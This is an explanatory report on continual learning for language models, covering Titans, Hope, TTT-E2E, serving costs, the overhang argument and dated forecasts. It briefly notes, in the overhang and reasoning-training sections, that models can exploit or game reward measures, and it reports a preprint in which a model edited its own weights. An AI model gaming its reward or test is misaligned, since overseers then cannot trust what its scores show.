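For each token *x*<sub>t</sub>, the model computes a key *k*<sub>t</sub> and a value *v*<sub>t</sub>. An ordinary Transformer would store both. Titans instead trains the memory network *M* to produce the value when it receives the key. The loss for each token is the squared error:

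ℓ(*M*; *x*<sub>t</sub>) = ‖*M*(*k*<sub>t</sub>) − *v*<sub>t</sub>‖²

The model then updates the memory's weights in two steps:

*S*<sub>t</sub> = η<sub>t</sub> · *S*<sub>t−1</sub> − θ<sub>t</sub> · ∇ℓ(*M*<sub>t−1</sub>; *x*<sub>t</sub>)

*M*<sub>t</sub> = (1 − α<sub>t</sub>) · *M*<sub>t−1</sub> + *S*<sub>t</sub>

The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which changing each weight would increase the error. It is large when the memory predicted the value badly, so Behrouz and colleagues treat it as a measure of surprise. θ sets the size of the correction. The momentum term, η, carries part of the previous correction forward, so a surprising passage keeps affecting the memory for several tokens. The forgetting term, α, shrinks everything already stored. The model computes new values of θ, η and α from each token.

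Take a memory with a single weight *m*, which multiplies the key by *m*. Suppose *m* is 0.2 and both the key and the value are 1. The output is 0.2 and the loss is 0.64. The gradient is 2(*m* · *k* − *v*) · *k*, or −1.6. If θ is 0.1, η is 0.5, α is 0.05 and the previous *S* was 0.1, then

*S* = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.21

*m* = 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.21 = 0.40

The memory's output for this key rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the loss falls to 0.36. To recall something later, the model passes a query through the memory network without changing the network's weights.

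If α stayed at 0.05 and nothing refreshed this weight, its content would halve about every 14 tokens. Titans can learn to set α close to zero for material worth keeping. But the invoice agent described earlier handles 20 million tokens a year, so keeping half of a memory for a year would require an average α of about 1 in 29 million.

Ordinary training before release determines how the model forms keys and values and how it sets the three numbers. In effect, developers train the model to be good at memorising. In these experiments, the training sequences were only 4,000 tokens long.

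The version that did best on long texts splits its input into segments. It uses each segment to query the memory, places the result in front of the segment, and applies attention to both. The output updates the memory. When the researchers hid an item in 16,000 tokens of text, this version found it 95% to 98% of the time, depending on the kind of item. Mamba2, another design that compresses text into a fixed amount of memory, found it at most 5% of the time.

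Forgetting helped, because a memory of fixed size has to make room for new information. When the researchers tested the memory network alone, removing the forgetting term lowered its accuracy on a long-context test from 92.7% to 85.6%.

*Titans Revisited* (Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri, 2025) rebuilt the design on a small scale because Google had not released its code. Adding the memory improved results. In film recommendation, the score for ranking the right film near the top of the list rose from 0.34 to 0.44, though an established system reached 0.45. The researchers then froze the rest of the model and trained only the memory on new articles. After 50 passes accuracy had hardly changed, and with more training it slowly fell. They suggest that the frozen layers kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. In most tests the models read text in pieces of at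 most 128 tokens, so the results are weak evidence of how a large version would perform. But the test with new articles is closer to learning on the job than finding an item in a long text is.

### Blocks that learn at different speeds

A Transformer's parts adapt at two extremes. Attention responds to every new token but keeps nothing once the context has gone. The feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold much of what the model learned in pretraining, never change after release. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, propose to fill the gap with a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different intervals. A block with interval *C* keeps its weights fixed for *C* tokens, adds up the corrections, and then applies them together:

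*W* ← *W* − Σ η<sub>t</sub> · ∇*L*(*W*; *x*<sub>t</sub>), summed over the last *C* tokens

Here *W* stands for the block's weights, *L* for the error in predicting the next token, and η for the step size. At 80,000 tokens a day, a block with an interval of 2,000 tokens would change 40 times a day, and one with an interval of 400,000 would change once every five working days. Fast blocks adapt more quickly than slow ones but retain less. If new material overwrites something in a fast block, a slower block may still hold it. In some versions the fast block can recover it, because its starting weights depend on what the slower blocks have learned.

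The full design, Hope, puts these blocks after a modified Titans memory that also generates its own training targets and learning rates. A simpler variant keeps ordinary attention and changes only the feed-forward blocks. Developers can make this variant from an existing model. The researchers did so with versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, setting the feed-forward blocks to update at different speeds and training the models on another 15 billion tokens. If this works at larger scales, developers will be able to keep their existing models, which Sutton and Javed's plan would require them to discard.

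The adapted Llama models first learned to sort text into a growing set of categories. The three tests covered 150 kinds of request to a digital assistant, 77 kinds of bank query and 70 Wikipedia topics. The adapted models did better than elastic weight consolidation and a method with a separate classifier. They also did better than the same Llama models using only in-context learning. Those models had received the same 15 billion tokens of extra training, so the new blocks probably account for the difference.

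In a second experiment, adapted models learned to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the context. Ordinary in-context learning worked for each language separately, but performance dropped sharply when the model had to learn one after the other. Each extra level of memory reduced this drop, and a model with three extra levels did almost as well as in-context learning had on one language at a time.

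The most striking result is on BABILong, a test that scatters a few facts through very long documents and asks questions that require combining them. A small Hope model still performed well at ten million tokens, about six months' work for the invoice agent, while Titans deteriorated quickly beyond one million. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* puts Hope's accuracy above 90%. But the researchers had fine-tuned Hope for this test, and they warn that performance can drop significantly otherwise, because the slower blocks need to adapt to the task first. With an office agent, nobody would know in advance what kind of question someone would ask in month six. GPT-4 failed at somewhere between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, but it had not been fine-tuned for the test and is now an old model.

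Hope is also weak at exact recall. A version with 1.3 billion weights, trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens, averaged 58.0% on tests of language and common sense, compared with 53.4% for a Transformer. But when models had to retrieve one of several similar items from 16,000 tokens, Hope succeeded 14.8% of the time and a Transformer 61.4%. The variant of Hope that kept attention scored 60.8%, about the same as the Transformer.

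Hope scored 100% on small problems that require tracking a changing state, such as whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of ones, while the Transformer mostly failed. This supports the objection by Byrnes's readers that a Transformer's fixed depth is a bigger obstacle than imitation. The older LSTM also scored 100%, though it is much slower to train.

### Learning by predicting the text itself

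Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, do without the special loss for keys and values. Their method, TTT-E2E, continues ordinary next-token training on whatever the model is reading:

1. The model reads about 1,000 tokens and predicts each one from those before it. Its attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens.
2. It calculates how its weights should have differed to predict this text better.
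3. It changes the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network accordingly and reads the next 1,000 tokens.

For a batch of *b* tokens, the update is

*W*<sub>i</sub> = *W*<sub>i−1</sub> − η · (1/*b*) · Σ ∇ℓ<sub>t</sub>(*W*<sub>i−1</sub>)

where ℓ<sub>t</sub> is the error on token *t*. Each block that changes also contains a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed, to protect knowledge from pretraining.

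TTT-E2E resembles an older technique called dynamic evaluation, and the broader idea of weights that change quickly dates from the 1980s. The main addition in TTT-E2E is that it trains the starting weights to predict well when the model keeps updating them as it reads, whereas ordinary pretraining trains weights to predict well without further updates. In a toy model without attention, updates from ordinary starting weights helped only slightly, but with specially prepared starting weights, the model predicted text almost as well as one with full attention.

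Tandon and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion weights, using 164 billion tokens for the largest, and tested them on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. At every length tested, TTT-E2E predicted text slightly better than a Transformer with full attention. It also processed the longest inputs 2.7 times as fast, because its computation per token did not grow with input length.

Part of the improvement did not come from accumulated learning. Most of the lead came from the early part of each text and was already present before the first update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights have an easier task because they only have to handle the next stretch of text, not everything that might follow. The updates still mattered in long texts, where the same kind of model fell well behind full attention without them.

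The updates preserved hardly any exact details. When a pass-key was hidden in 128,000 tokens of text, full attention found it 99% of the time and TTT-E2E found it 6% of the time. TTT-E2E's 8,000-token attention window covers about 6% of a text that long. The window covers an eighth of a 64,000-token text, where TTT-E2E scored 13%, and a quarter of a 32,000-token text, where it scored 24%. The model seems to have found the pass-key only when the window contained it. An invoice agent with this design might learn an office's general habits but would still need notes to recall the amount of a disputed payment.

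Gundlach and colleagues' work on scale suggests checking whether a method's advantage grows with model size. TTT-E2E's lead over full attention shrank as models grew to about 760 million weights, then roughly levelled off. The levelling off is encouraging for using TTT-E2E in larger models, but the Transformer's lead over the LSTM widened as models grew.

| Design | Largest model | Training text |
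|---|---|---|
| Titans | 760 million weights | 30 billion tokens |
| Hope, trained from scratch | 1.3 billion weights | 100 billion tokens |
| Llama 3 with Hope's memory blocks | 8 billion weights | 15 billion tokens after its original training |
| TTT-E2E | 3 billion weights | 164 billion tokens |

DeepSeek's R1 had more than 80 times as many weights as the largest of these. In early 2026, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reported finding nobody using Titans at a larger scale, though Jeff Dean of Google had mentioned that future Gemini models might incorporate it. Later work has mostly widened the range of uses. *Decision Titan* (2026) applies a Titans-style memory to reinforcement learning from recorded data. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) has a reasoning model with 4 billion weights select the relevant passages of a long input before training on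 them. The choice of passages considerably affected the results, so a model benefits from deciding what to learn even within a single input.

### Lasting learning or a longer context

Most of these experiments test whether a model can use something it read earlier in the same input. A context window also makes this possible, although changing weights can take less computation on long texts. In their account of Nested Learning, Behrouz and colleagues classify test-time training as a form of in-context learning, in which the acquired knowledge "does not persist once the current context is removed". The experiment with two languages comes closest to continual learning, because the model had to keep one skill while acquiring another, but it did both within one context.

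A developer could save the changed weights at the end of one session and load them at the start of the next. Some evidence suggests this can help. Tandon and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a robot-control model improved much more when it kept its updates from one moment to the next instead of resetting. A language model that kept its updates would no longer have frozen weights, so Byrnes's argument about imitation would not apply to it.

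Saved weights would still have to remain useful over months. TTT-E2E was trained on texts of at most 128,000 tokens. Training it to retain a lesson for six months at the invoice agent's rate would require sequences of ten million tokens, about 78 times as long. Training is already a bottleneck, since at 8,000 tokens, the length used for most pretraining, it runs 3.4 times slower than for an ordinary Transformer. Tandon and colleagues think that starting from an existing model could remove most of this extra training time, but they have not yet tried it.

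The training signal is also a problem, because next-token prediction makes a model better at predicting whatever text it reads, including a record of its own mistakes. Tandon and colleagues suggest that a model might filter or rewrite the text before learning from it. This would make test-time training similar to SEAL, the system that writes its own training data.

In a direct test, an agent would work through a batch of invoices on Monday and learn a freight rule from them. Researchers would save its weights, delete the text, and check on Tuesday whether it still applied the rule. They would repeat this for six months and keep testing the agent's older abilities. Until they do, the results for Titans, Hope and TTT-E2E are better evidence for processing long contexts efficiently than for learning on the job.

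### The cost of separate weights

Companies that run language models save money by serving many users together. A chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory to produce each token, but if a hundred users share the same weights, it can fetch them once for all hundred. Test-time training removes part of this saving because each user's copy of the weights soon differs from everyone else's.

The 760-million-weight version of TTT-E2E changes 88 million of its weights. To serve a hundred users at once, the chip would have to fetch the 672 million shared weights and a hundred separate sets of 88 million, or about 9.5 billion weights. That is more than twelve times what it would fetch if the users shared all the weights.

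But an ordinary Transformer also has to fetch separate data for each user: the stored keys and values for every token in that user's context. If each of the model's 24 layers stores a key and a value of 1,536 numbers each, one token requires about 74,000 numbers. The 88 million separate weights are then equivalent to only about 1,200 tokens of context. That is a lot to add to a short chat, but little for an agent that would otherwise keep 100,000 tokens in context.

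The burden is greater for Hope, which can change almost all of its weights. If every weight in an 8-billion-weight model differed between users, each user's copy would take 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a thousand copies would take 16 terabytes. The model also has to calculate the updates, and Titans needs extra space for its momentum term, which is as large as the memory.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* therefore expects the first uses to be ones where many people can share an update. A provider could add recent news to a model for everyone, or a large company could pay for a version trained on its own code and documents. The article compares the cost of a company's own version with the $200,000 or more it pays a senior engineer each year, but doesn't estimate that cost. A small invoice office would find the expense harder to justify.

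### The overhang argument

In AI, an overhang is ability that systems have built up but cannot yet fully use because one component is missing. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that lasting memory may be such a component. If methods like Titans and Hope let a model move information from its context window into its weights, it could keep and build on what it learned during long projects. Progress might then come suddenly, because the other components would already be in place.

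The article uses reasoning models as a precedent for continual learning. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, found that this length had doubled about every seven months over six years. The article cites evidence that it has doubled every four to five months since 2024, and many people attribute the acceleration to reinforcement learning. The author thinks continual learning could have a similar effect if the techniques work at scale and no other major obstacle appears.

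One commenter thought the training data was already another obstacle. Developers teach models to handle long inputs with books, documents and unrelated snippets joined together. These texts rarely show anyone failing at a task, receiving feedback and improving. The commenter argued that Titans might already be capable of a crude form of continual learning, but nobody would know because nobody had trained it on examples of continual learning.

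The commenter saw three possible remedies. Developers could collect better data, which would be expensive. They could use reinforcement learning on tasks that require lasting learning, but this is inefficient, and few open-ended tasks have rewards that a model can't exploit. Or they could build the tendency to learn into the model's design. The commenter considered TTT-E2E the closest existing example of this third approach.

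Another commenter replied that people also have some of this built in, since their emotions mark certain events as important, and that loosely similar mechanisms might work in a machine. The commenter added that developers could instead fine-tune a model on selected experience, perhaps putting the new skills in a small set of removable weights to protect its other abilities. The commenter also thought that nobody knows how much continual learning would be needed, or how good it would have to be, to change the pace of progress.

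The objection about data weakens the case for a sudden jump, because making Titans or Hope larger would not supply the missing examples. But it also makes the remaining work look more like familiar engineering. Companies such as Cursor already record long sequences of attempts, errors and corrections. Most of these records cover a single task, so it is hard to use them to train models to learn over months.

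## How to judge the difficulty against reasoning-model training

Reasoning models arrived quickly because their developers already had nearly everything they needed. The table compares the starting points of reasoning models and of deep learning in 2012 with the four approaches to continual learning.

| | Ability already there | Training signal | Test that shows progress | Known algorithms | Cost | Largest scale tested |
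|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deep learning, 2012** | None, since weights started random | 1.2 million labelled photographs | Yearly ImageNet contest | Backpropagation, convolutional networks | Five to six days on two GPUs | 60 million weights |
| **Reasoning models, 2024** | Some correct solutions | Automatic check of each answer | AIME and similar exams | Reinforcement learning | Longer answers | 671 billion weights |
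| **Training without forgetting** | Pretraining reduces forgetting | Old examples, if someone kept them | Mostly artificial image tasks | Replay, consolidation, unit replacement | Extra training, perhaps a new model | 7 billion weights, one or two rounds |
| **Memory outside the weights** | Strong learning within a context | None for saving notes, later success for improving them | *Continual Learning Bench*, from 2026 | Retrieval, compaction | More text to read for each task | Leading commercial models |
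| **Training on deployment experience** | Can follow a demonstration in context | Users' reactions, where they come quickly | Trials on live users | Reinforcement learning, self-distillation | Large batches, and more for separate versions | A commercial coding model that all users share |
| **Test-time training** | Little until developers train for it | Prediction of the next token | Long documents read in one session | Gradient descent from prepared weights | Separate weights for each user | 8 billion weights |

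### Where the comparison holds

Continual learning seems most similar to reasoning training in the abilities and algorithms developers can start from. Today's models already learn well within a context, and training can build on this ability, much as R1-Zero's training built on its occasional correct solutions. Every approach also has algorithms that can already be run. This is only limited reassurance, because deep learning had its basic algorithm for 26 years before its breakthrough in 2012.

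Agents' starting ability also varies by task. Agents in *Continual Learning Bench* made some use of past experience, but none learned to combine the medical studies, so a training run on that task would begin with almost no successes to reward.

The training signal is the largest difference. In June 2025, Patel compared training an AI to operate a computer with training reasoning models. Training a model on checkable mathematics and code sounds simple, he wrote, yet it took two years to get from GPT-4 to o1. (The gap to o1-preview was about 18 months.) He expected computer use to be harder, partly because an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had done the job properly. This problem is far worse for learning over six months.

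R1-Zero's training run included about 5.3 million attempts, which would have totaled about 174 billion tokens if each had used 32,768. Six months in the invoice office, at 80,000 tokens a day for 130 working days, comes to 10.4 million tokens for a single attempt. By this rough calculation, 174 billion tokens would cover about 17,000 such attempts. At 512 attempts per step, that is enough for about 33 training steps, compared with 10,400 in R1-Zero's run.

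Developers would look for a shortcut, and reasoning training offers some hope of one. Patel (2026) points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that developers first got reasoning models to work on high-school mathematics and simple programming, and that the models then proved useful in many other fields. Practice on short lessons might likewise teach a general skill of learning. He suggests several measures a program could check, including how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. He was answering an objection from Cindy Wu, who had argued that most of the work is finding a measure a model can't game.

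ARC-AGI-3 was a rough trial of the video-game measure, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with its provider's context management. Yet in the same November 2026 discussion, Patel said GPT-6 still couldn't be his video editor. A model can evidently become very good at learning a new game in one session without becoming good at learning a job. A better proxy would have to reward the model for using a lesson much later, after unrelated work.

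Test-time training has the widest gap between what researchers have shown and what a product would need. After Google published Nested Learning, an investor asked its lead author, Ali Behrouz, how close it came to continual learning. Behrouz said it might be enough but he doubted it, according to Transformer. Bing Liu told Transformer that the method probably just makes a model forget a little less. The roboticist Chris Paxton thought Hope, which then had at most 1.3 billion weights, was far from usable on anything beyond toy tasks. A later version with 8 billion weights is closer to the size a product would need, but nobody has tested it on months of work.

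Only some parts of continual learning resemble reasoning-model training. Teaching a model to take better notes, or to pick up habits that thousands of users share, looks a lot like it because feedback is plentiful and everyone can use the same weights. Learning one office's unwritten rules over six months is different because feedback is scarce and slow, and the result is useful to only one customer.

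### Estimating the chance from the problem's age

Another approach is to ignore the details and ask how long the problem has been open. If it has been open for *t* years and nothing else is known, one simple rule puts the chance of a solution in the next *s* years at

*s* / (*t* + *s*)

To derive it, let *T* be the total time from when the problem is posed to when it is solved, and assume that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in that period. Then *t*/*T* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The problem is solved within *s* years if *T* is less than *t* + *s*, which means *t*/*T* is greater than *t*/(*t* + *s*). The probability of that is 1 − *t*/(*t* + *s*), or *s*/(*t* + *s*).

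Setting *s* equal to *t* gives a probability of one half, so the rule always gives even odds that the problem will stay open for as long again as it has already. At the end of 2026, the results for continual learning are as follows:

| Counting from | Years open | Chance of a solution by the end of 2031 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989, when psychologists described catastrophic forgetting | 37 | 12% | 2063 |
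| 2012, when deep learning took over computer vision | 14 | 26% | 2040 |
| Mid-2020, when GPT-3 showed in-context learning | 6.5 | 43% | Mid-2033 |
| March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 | 3.75 | 57% | Late 2030 |
| Mid-2025, when interest surged | 1.5 | 77% | Mid-2028 |

The starting date determines the answer because it is the only information about the problem that the rule uses. Choosing a date means deciding which problem researchers have failed to solve. In 1989 the problem was how to stop a small network from forgetting one task when it learned another. In 2025 Patel described the problem of making a capable language model learn a job, which nobody could have worked on before such models existed.

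Two papers give some support for a late date. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that the field spent years on the wrong problems. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, July 2026) also questions the field's traditional goal. According to the paper, most of the literature assumes that a lifelong learner should come close to a model trained on all its tasks together, and should therefore retain everything. If researchers were pursuing the wrong goal, their failures are weaker evidence of how hard the right one is.

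But mid-2025 is too late a start date. People had noticed that chatbots forget their users well before Patel's essay made the problem famous. The rule's main assumption is also that we are looking at a random point in the problem's life. A date soon after a surge of interest isn't random, because people tend to get interested in a problem when they need a solution or think one is near. For learning on the job with a language model, a start date between GPT-3 and GPT-4 seems most reasonable. That gives a roughly one-half chance of a solution by the end of 2031, though the choice of start date is a judgement that the rule can't check.

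The rule also counts a year when a few academics worked on the problem the same as a year when rich companies did. An alternative is to apply it to total effort instead of time. If yearly effort has doubled every four years and continues to do so, the five-year chance is 58% counting from 1989 and 86% counting from mid-2025. The starting date matters less here because the next five years would bring more work than all the years since 1989. If effort doubles only every ten years, the figure from 1989 is 31%. Nobody has a good measure of this effort, so the assumed growth rate is doubtful too.

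### Mathematical conjectures as a check

Mathematics can be used to test the rule because many of its problems have known starting dates. In 2014, the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, and it updated the list in 2020. It then estimated the share of conjectures that remained open after any given number of years, using both solved and unsolved conjectures. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the results closely fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years.

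On an exponential curve, the hazard rate never changes. The hazard rate is the chance that someone solves a problem during a year, given that it was still open when the year began. A half-life of 117 years makes it

1 − 2<sup>−1/117</sup> = 0.6% a year,

or about 2.9% over five years. A conjecture that has been open for a century is as likely to fall next year as one that a mathematician posed last week.

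The conjecture data disagree with the simple rule in two ways. Under the rule, the hazard rate falls as a problem gets older, but in the data age makes no difference. The rule also gives a five-year chance as low as 2.9% only for a problem that has been open for about 166 years. If continual learning behaved like a conjecture, choosing between 1989 and 2025 as the starting date would not change the forecast.

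There are good reasons not to apply the 2.9% directly to continual learning. Wikipedia mentions conjectures that people remember, and Bergal notes that a conjecture may be memorable because it was unusually hard. Old conjectures may also be more likely to be remembered if someone solved them, which would bias the estimate the other way. The last hundred years contribute few data points. Continual learning can also arrive in partial versions that are already worth selling, whereas a conjecture is stated exactly and is either proved or not.

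The past rate may no longer hold even for mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its then unreleased model Astra had made ten further mathematical advances, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős (Quanta Magazine, 2026). In November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859. If that is right, a problem with a 0.6% chance of being solved in any given year was solved soon after AI models began to work on it.

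The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He thinks machine learning could see similar gains. It is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power for experiments, but it also attracts more money and attention. Continual learning could be much messier than mathematics, because a program can check a proof soon after a model writes it, but nobody can check six months of learning that quickly without a good simulation.

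The conjecture data give a reason to distrust the 77% figure, since famous hard problems have usually stayed open for a long time. But the data are a poor basis for a forecast, because they show how quickly problems were solved when only people did the work.

### Forecasts with dates

Several people have given dates for continual learning or for a kind of AI that would probably require it, but their definitions differ widely.

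| Forecaster | Made in | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | Even odds by 2032 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | June 2025 | The same | 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Adam Khoja | October 2025 | A publicly released model scores above 95% on the test in *A Definition of AGI* | 50% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 |
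| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | About a decade |
| Sholto Douglas | December 2025 | Continual learning "solved in a satisfying way" | During 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | April 2026 | Human-level AI | 2028 or 2029 |

Patel's definition is the most demanding one that deals with learning directly. His example is an AI video editor that after six months understands his preferences, channel and audience as deeply as a human editor would. He thought someone might well find a way to do this in seven years, since GPT-1 had appeared only seven years earlier. He also expected the yearly chance of AGI to fall sharply after 2030, when companies could no longer increase computing power at the same pace.

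Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied under Patel's essay that this was their only serious disagreement. He expected AI systems that program better than any human to speed up research, so that an advance that seemed due in 2032 would come years earlier. In his scenario, a clumsy first version of continual learning arrives in early 2027, with developers adding a round of fine-tuning every week and later every day, using more and more data from real work. By March 2026, Cursor was already ahead of the scenario in how often it made updates, though in a narrow product.

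Khoja's forecast covers much more than memory, but it implies a minimum score for memory. To pass 95% overall, even a model that was perfect at everything else would need more than half of the marks for long-term memory storage. Khoja must therefore think it at least 50% likely that some model will score that high by the end of 2028. This is probably an easier target than Patel's editor, since a model can pass a memory test without improving at a job for six months.

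Khoja's two figures also imply that the yearly chance of a model passing rises over time. A 50% chance between October 2025 and the end of 2028 works out at about 20% a year. If no model has passed by then, his figures give a 60% chance over the next two years (30 of the remaining 50 points), or about 37% a year. The age rule would instead lower the yearly chance after a failure. A rising chance makes sense if Khoja believes that work on every missing ability is advancing and that the last of them will soon be ready, but less sense if one of them needs an idea that nobody has had.

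Khoja has kept the same figures, and in a later note on his article with Hiscott he wrote that the latest models made him more confident in them. Karpathy's decade and Hassabis's dates cover everything human-level AI needs. Hassabis counts continuous learning among the missing parts, so his dates imply a solution by 2028 or 2029. Karpathy's estimate allows for one well before 2035.

Patel has changed his mind the most. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote on 13 November that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He thought this would lead to AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Such a system would presumably have to learn on the job as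 well as those experts do, so the new date implies a solution to continual learning at least two years earlier than his forecast of 2032.

The change has little to do with continual learning. He expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as the field made in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. In December 2025 he found this route implausible. He now thinks AI can improve at research first, because programs can check many of its results, and acquire more general abilities afterwards.

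His revision moves the date earlier but doesn't make the advance smaller. If research ran six times faster for five years, it would cover 30 years of work at the old pace. The age rule, counted from 1989, would then give 30/(37 + 30), or 45%, instead of 12%. In that case, a breakthrough as large as deep learning could arrive by 2031, so an early date would not be evidence that the problem had been easy.

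Others still expect slower progress. Patel's (2026) *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, for a 27 November episode of his podcast, summarised a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, yet he expected AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam by the year after the discussion. Like Patel's remark about his editor, this forecast implies that learning a game quickly is much easier than doing everyone's job.

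### Whether anyone solved it in 2026

Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made his prediction on the *No Priors* podcast, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). His is the only forecast in the table whose deadline has nearly passed. He did not define "satisfying", so whether the prediction comes true depends partly on the standard he had in mind.

The prediction has failed if the test is whether AI can do the work of Patel's video editor. On 24 November, Patel said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, but couldn't do his video editing. This is one user's judgement, but it concerns the same example he gave in 2025. He was also arguing that superintelligence was close, so he had no reason to play down the model's abilities.

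Research from November also falls short of a solution. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of its own weights directly, without a training run. The model received graded answers to practice math problems and could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But in the eight sessions reported for this version of the experiment, it submitted only three edits, and one made no significant difference. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves.

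Each session also started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. The experiment therefore demonstrates self-modification more than continual learning. The researchers tested one family of models on mathematics, and no independent group appears to have repeated the work.

Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology, is closer to ordinary use. One language model turns new information into articles, questions, and right and wrong answers, and developers then fine-tune another model on them. The researchers tested it on invented events set between 2030 and 2035, which could not have been in any model's training data. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that a version of Google's Gemma 3 answered 79.07% of questions correctly after this training, compared with 53.73% for an alternative method. A searchable database sometimes still worked better for exact figures,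 such as a hurricane's wind speed. The researchers have not yet used Synapse to keep updating a model with real news.

Douglas was partly right by the looser standard of useful, lasting improvement in some products, which agents' saved notes and Cursor's frequent updates might meet. But much of this existed or was under way when he spoke, and a prediction that the problem would be solved suggests more than further progress of the same kind.

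A laboratory could have a solution that it hasn't announced. Patel argued in 2025 that such a secret was unlikely to last, because competition pushes companies to release new methods quickly. By the end of November 2026, no major laboratory appeared to have claimed a solution. Unless one does so in December, Douglas's prediction, as most people would have understood it, will be wrong.

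## What a long failure within deep learning would imply

One missed forecast, such as the one for 2026, is weak evidence about how large the missing advance is. Five or ten years without a solution would be stronger evidence, but a failure that long could have several causes, only some of which involve the limits of deep learning.

### A test that a system could fail

Forecasters need to agree on a test in advance, because companies already sell partial successes and will call many of them continual learning. A suitable test is whether any deployed system improves at a job over six months as a competent new employee does. In the invoice office, the employee and the agent would start on the same day with the same records. Each month the supervisor would test both on new invoices whose correct treatment depends on something that came up during the work and wasn't in any document on the first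 day. The agent would pass if it did as well as the employee by the sixth month. It could store what it learned in notes, in its weights or anywhere else.

The rule about documents matters because an AI system might do a job well without learning on the job. In a February 2026 interview, Patel asked Amodei when an AI editor that had worked with Patel for six months would be as welcome to him as a human editor who had done the same. Amodei expected the AI to get there largely by studying Patel's old interviews, the history of edits and the online reactions, and by asking his staff questions. Patel suggested that AI had advanced quickly in programming because the codebase serves as an external memory, and he didn't know how many other jobs have one. Amodei answered that a model that reads the codebase into its context learns at once what a new engineer might need six months to learn.

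Amodei was at least 95% sure that AI would reach this level within ten years, and thought the odds were roughly even that it would do so in one to three years. If no such editor existed in 2036, that would be strong evidence against his view of the problem.

A system can also fail for reasons unrelated to learning. Amodei said that unreliable computer use was one of the things holding back deployment, although scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of operating a desktop computer, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in just over a year. An AI that can't operate the editing program won't get better at editing. A reader of the newsletter Astral Codex Ten described another case from the spring of 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 was playing Pokémon. The model wrote that it couldn't use an item, gave the correct reason, and predicted that another attempt would fail, then made several more attempts. Another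 reader blamed its frozen weights, but better memory would not have helped, because all of those statements were already close together in the context window.

A fair test should therefore include only agents that handle ordinary invoices as well as the employee does in the first month. If no agent met that condition, the test would provide no evidence about learning.

### How years of failure change the odds

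Suppose continual learning needs either ordinary engineering, a standard breakthrough or a deep-learning-scale breakthrough. A forecaster gives each hypothesis a starting probability and a hazard rate. The numbers below are illustrative guesses. After *n* years of failure, the probability of hypothesis *i* is

*P*<sub>i</sub>(*n*) = *p*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *h*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> *p*<sub>j</sub>(1 − *h*<sub>j</sub>)<sup>n</sup>

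where *p* is the starting probability and *h* is the hazard rate.

For five years, the top line is 0.30 × 0.60<sup>5</sup> = 0.023 for engineering, 0.50 × 0.80<sup>5</sup> = 0.164 for a standard breakthrough and 0.20 × 0.97<sup>5</sup> = 0.172 for a deep-learning-scale one. These add up to 0.359, so the forecaster initially gave a five-year failure a 36% probability. Dividing each number by the total gives the new probabilities.

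| What the solution needs | Starting probability | Hazard rate | After five years of failure | After ten years of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary engineering | 30% | 40% | 6% | 1% |
| A standard breakthrough | 50% | 20% | 46% | 26% |
| A deep-learning-scale breakthrough | 20% | 3% | 48% | 73% |

Five years of failure would nearly rule out the hypothesis that ordinary engineering is enough, but would barely change the probability that a standard breakthrough is needed. The hypothesis that the problem needs a breakthrough as large as deep learning becomes clearly the most likely only after ten years. The chance of a solution in the following year falls from 23% at the start to 13% after five years and 8% after ten.

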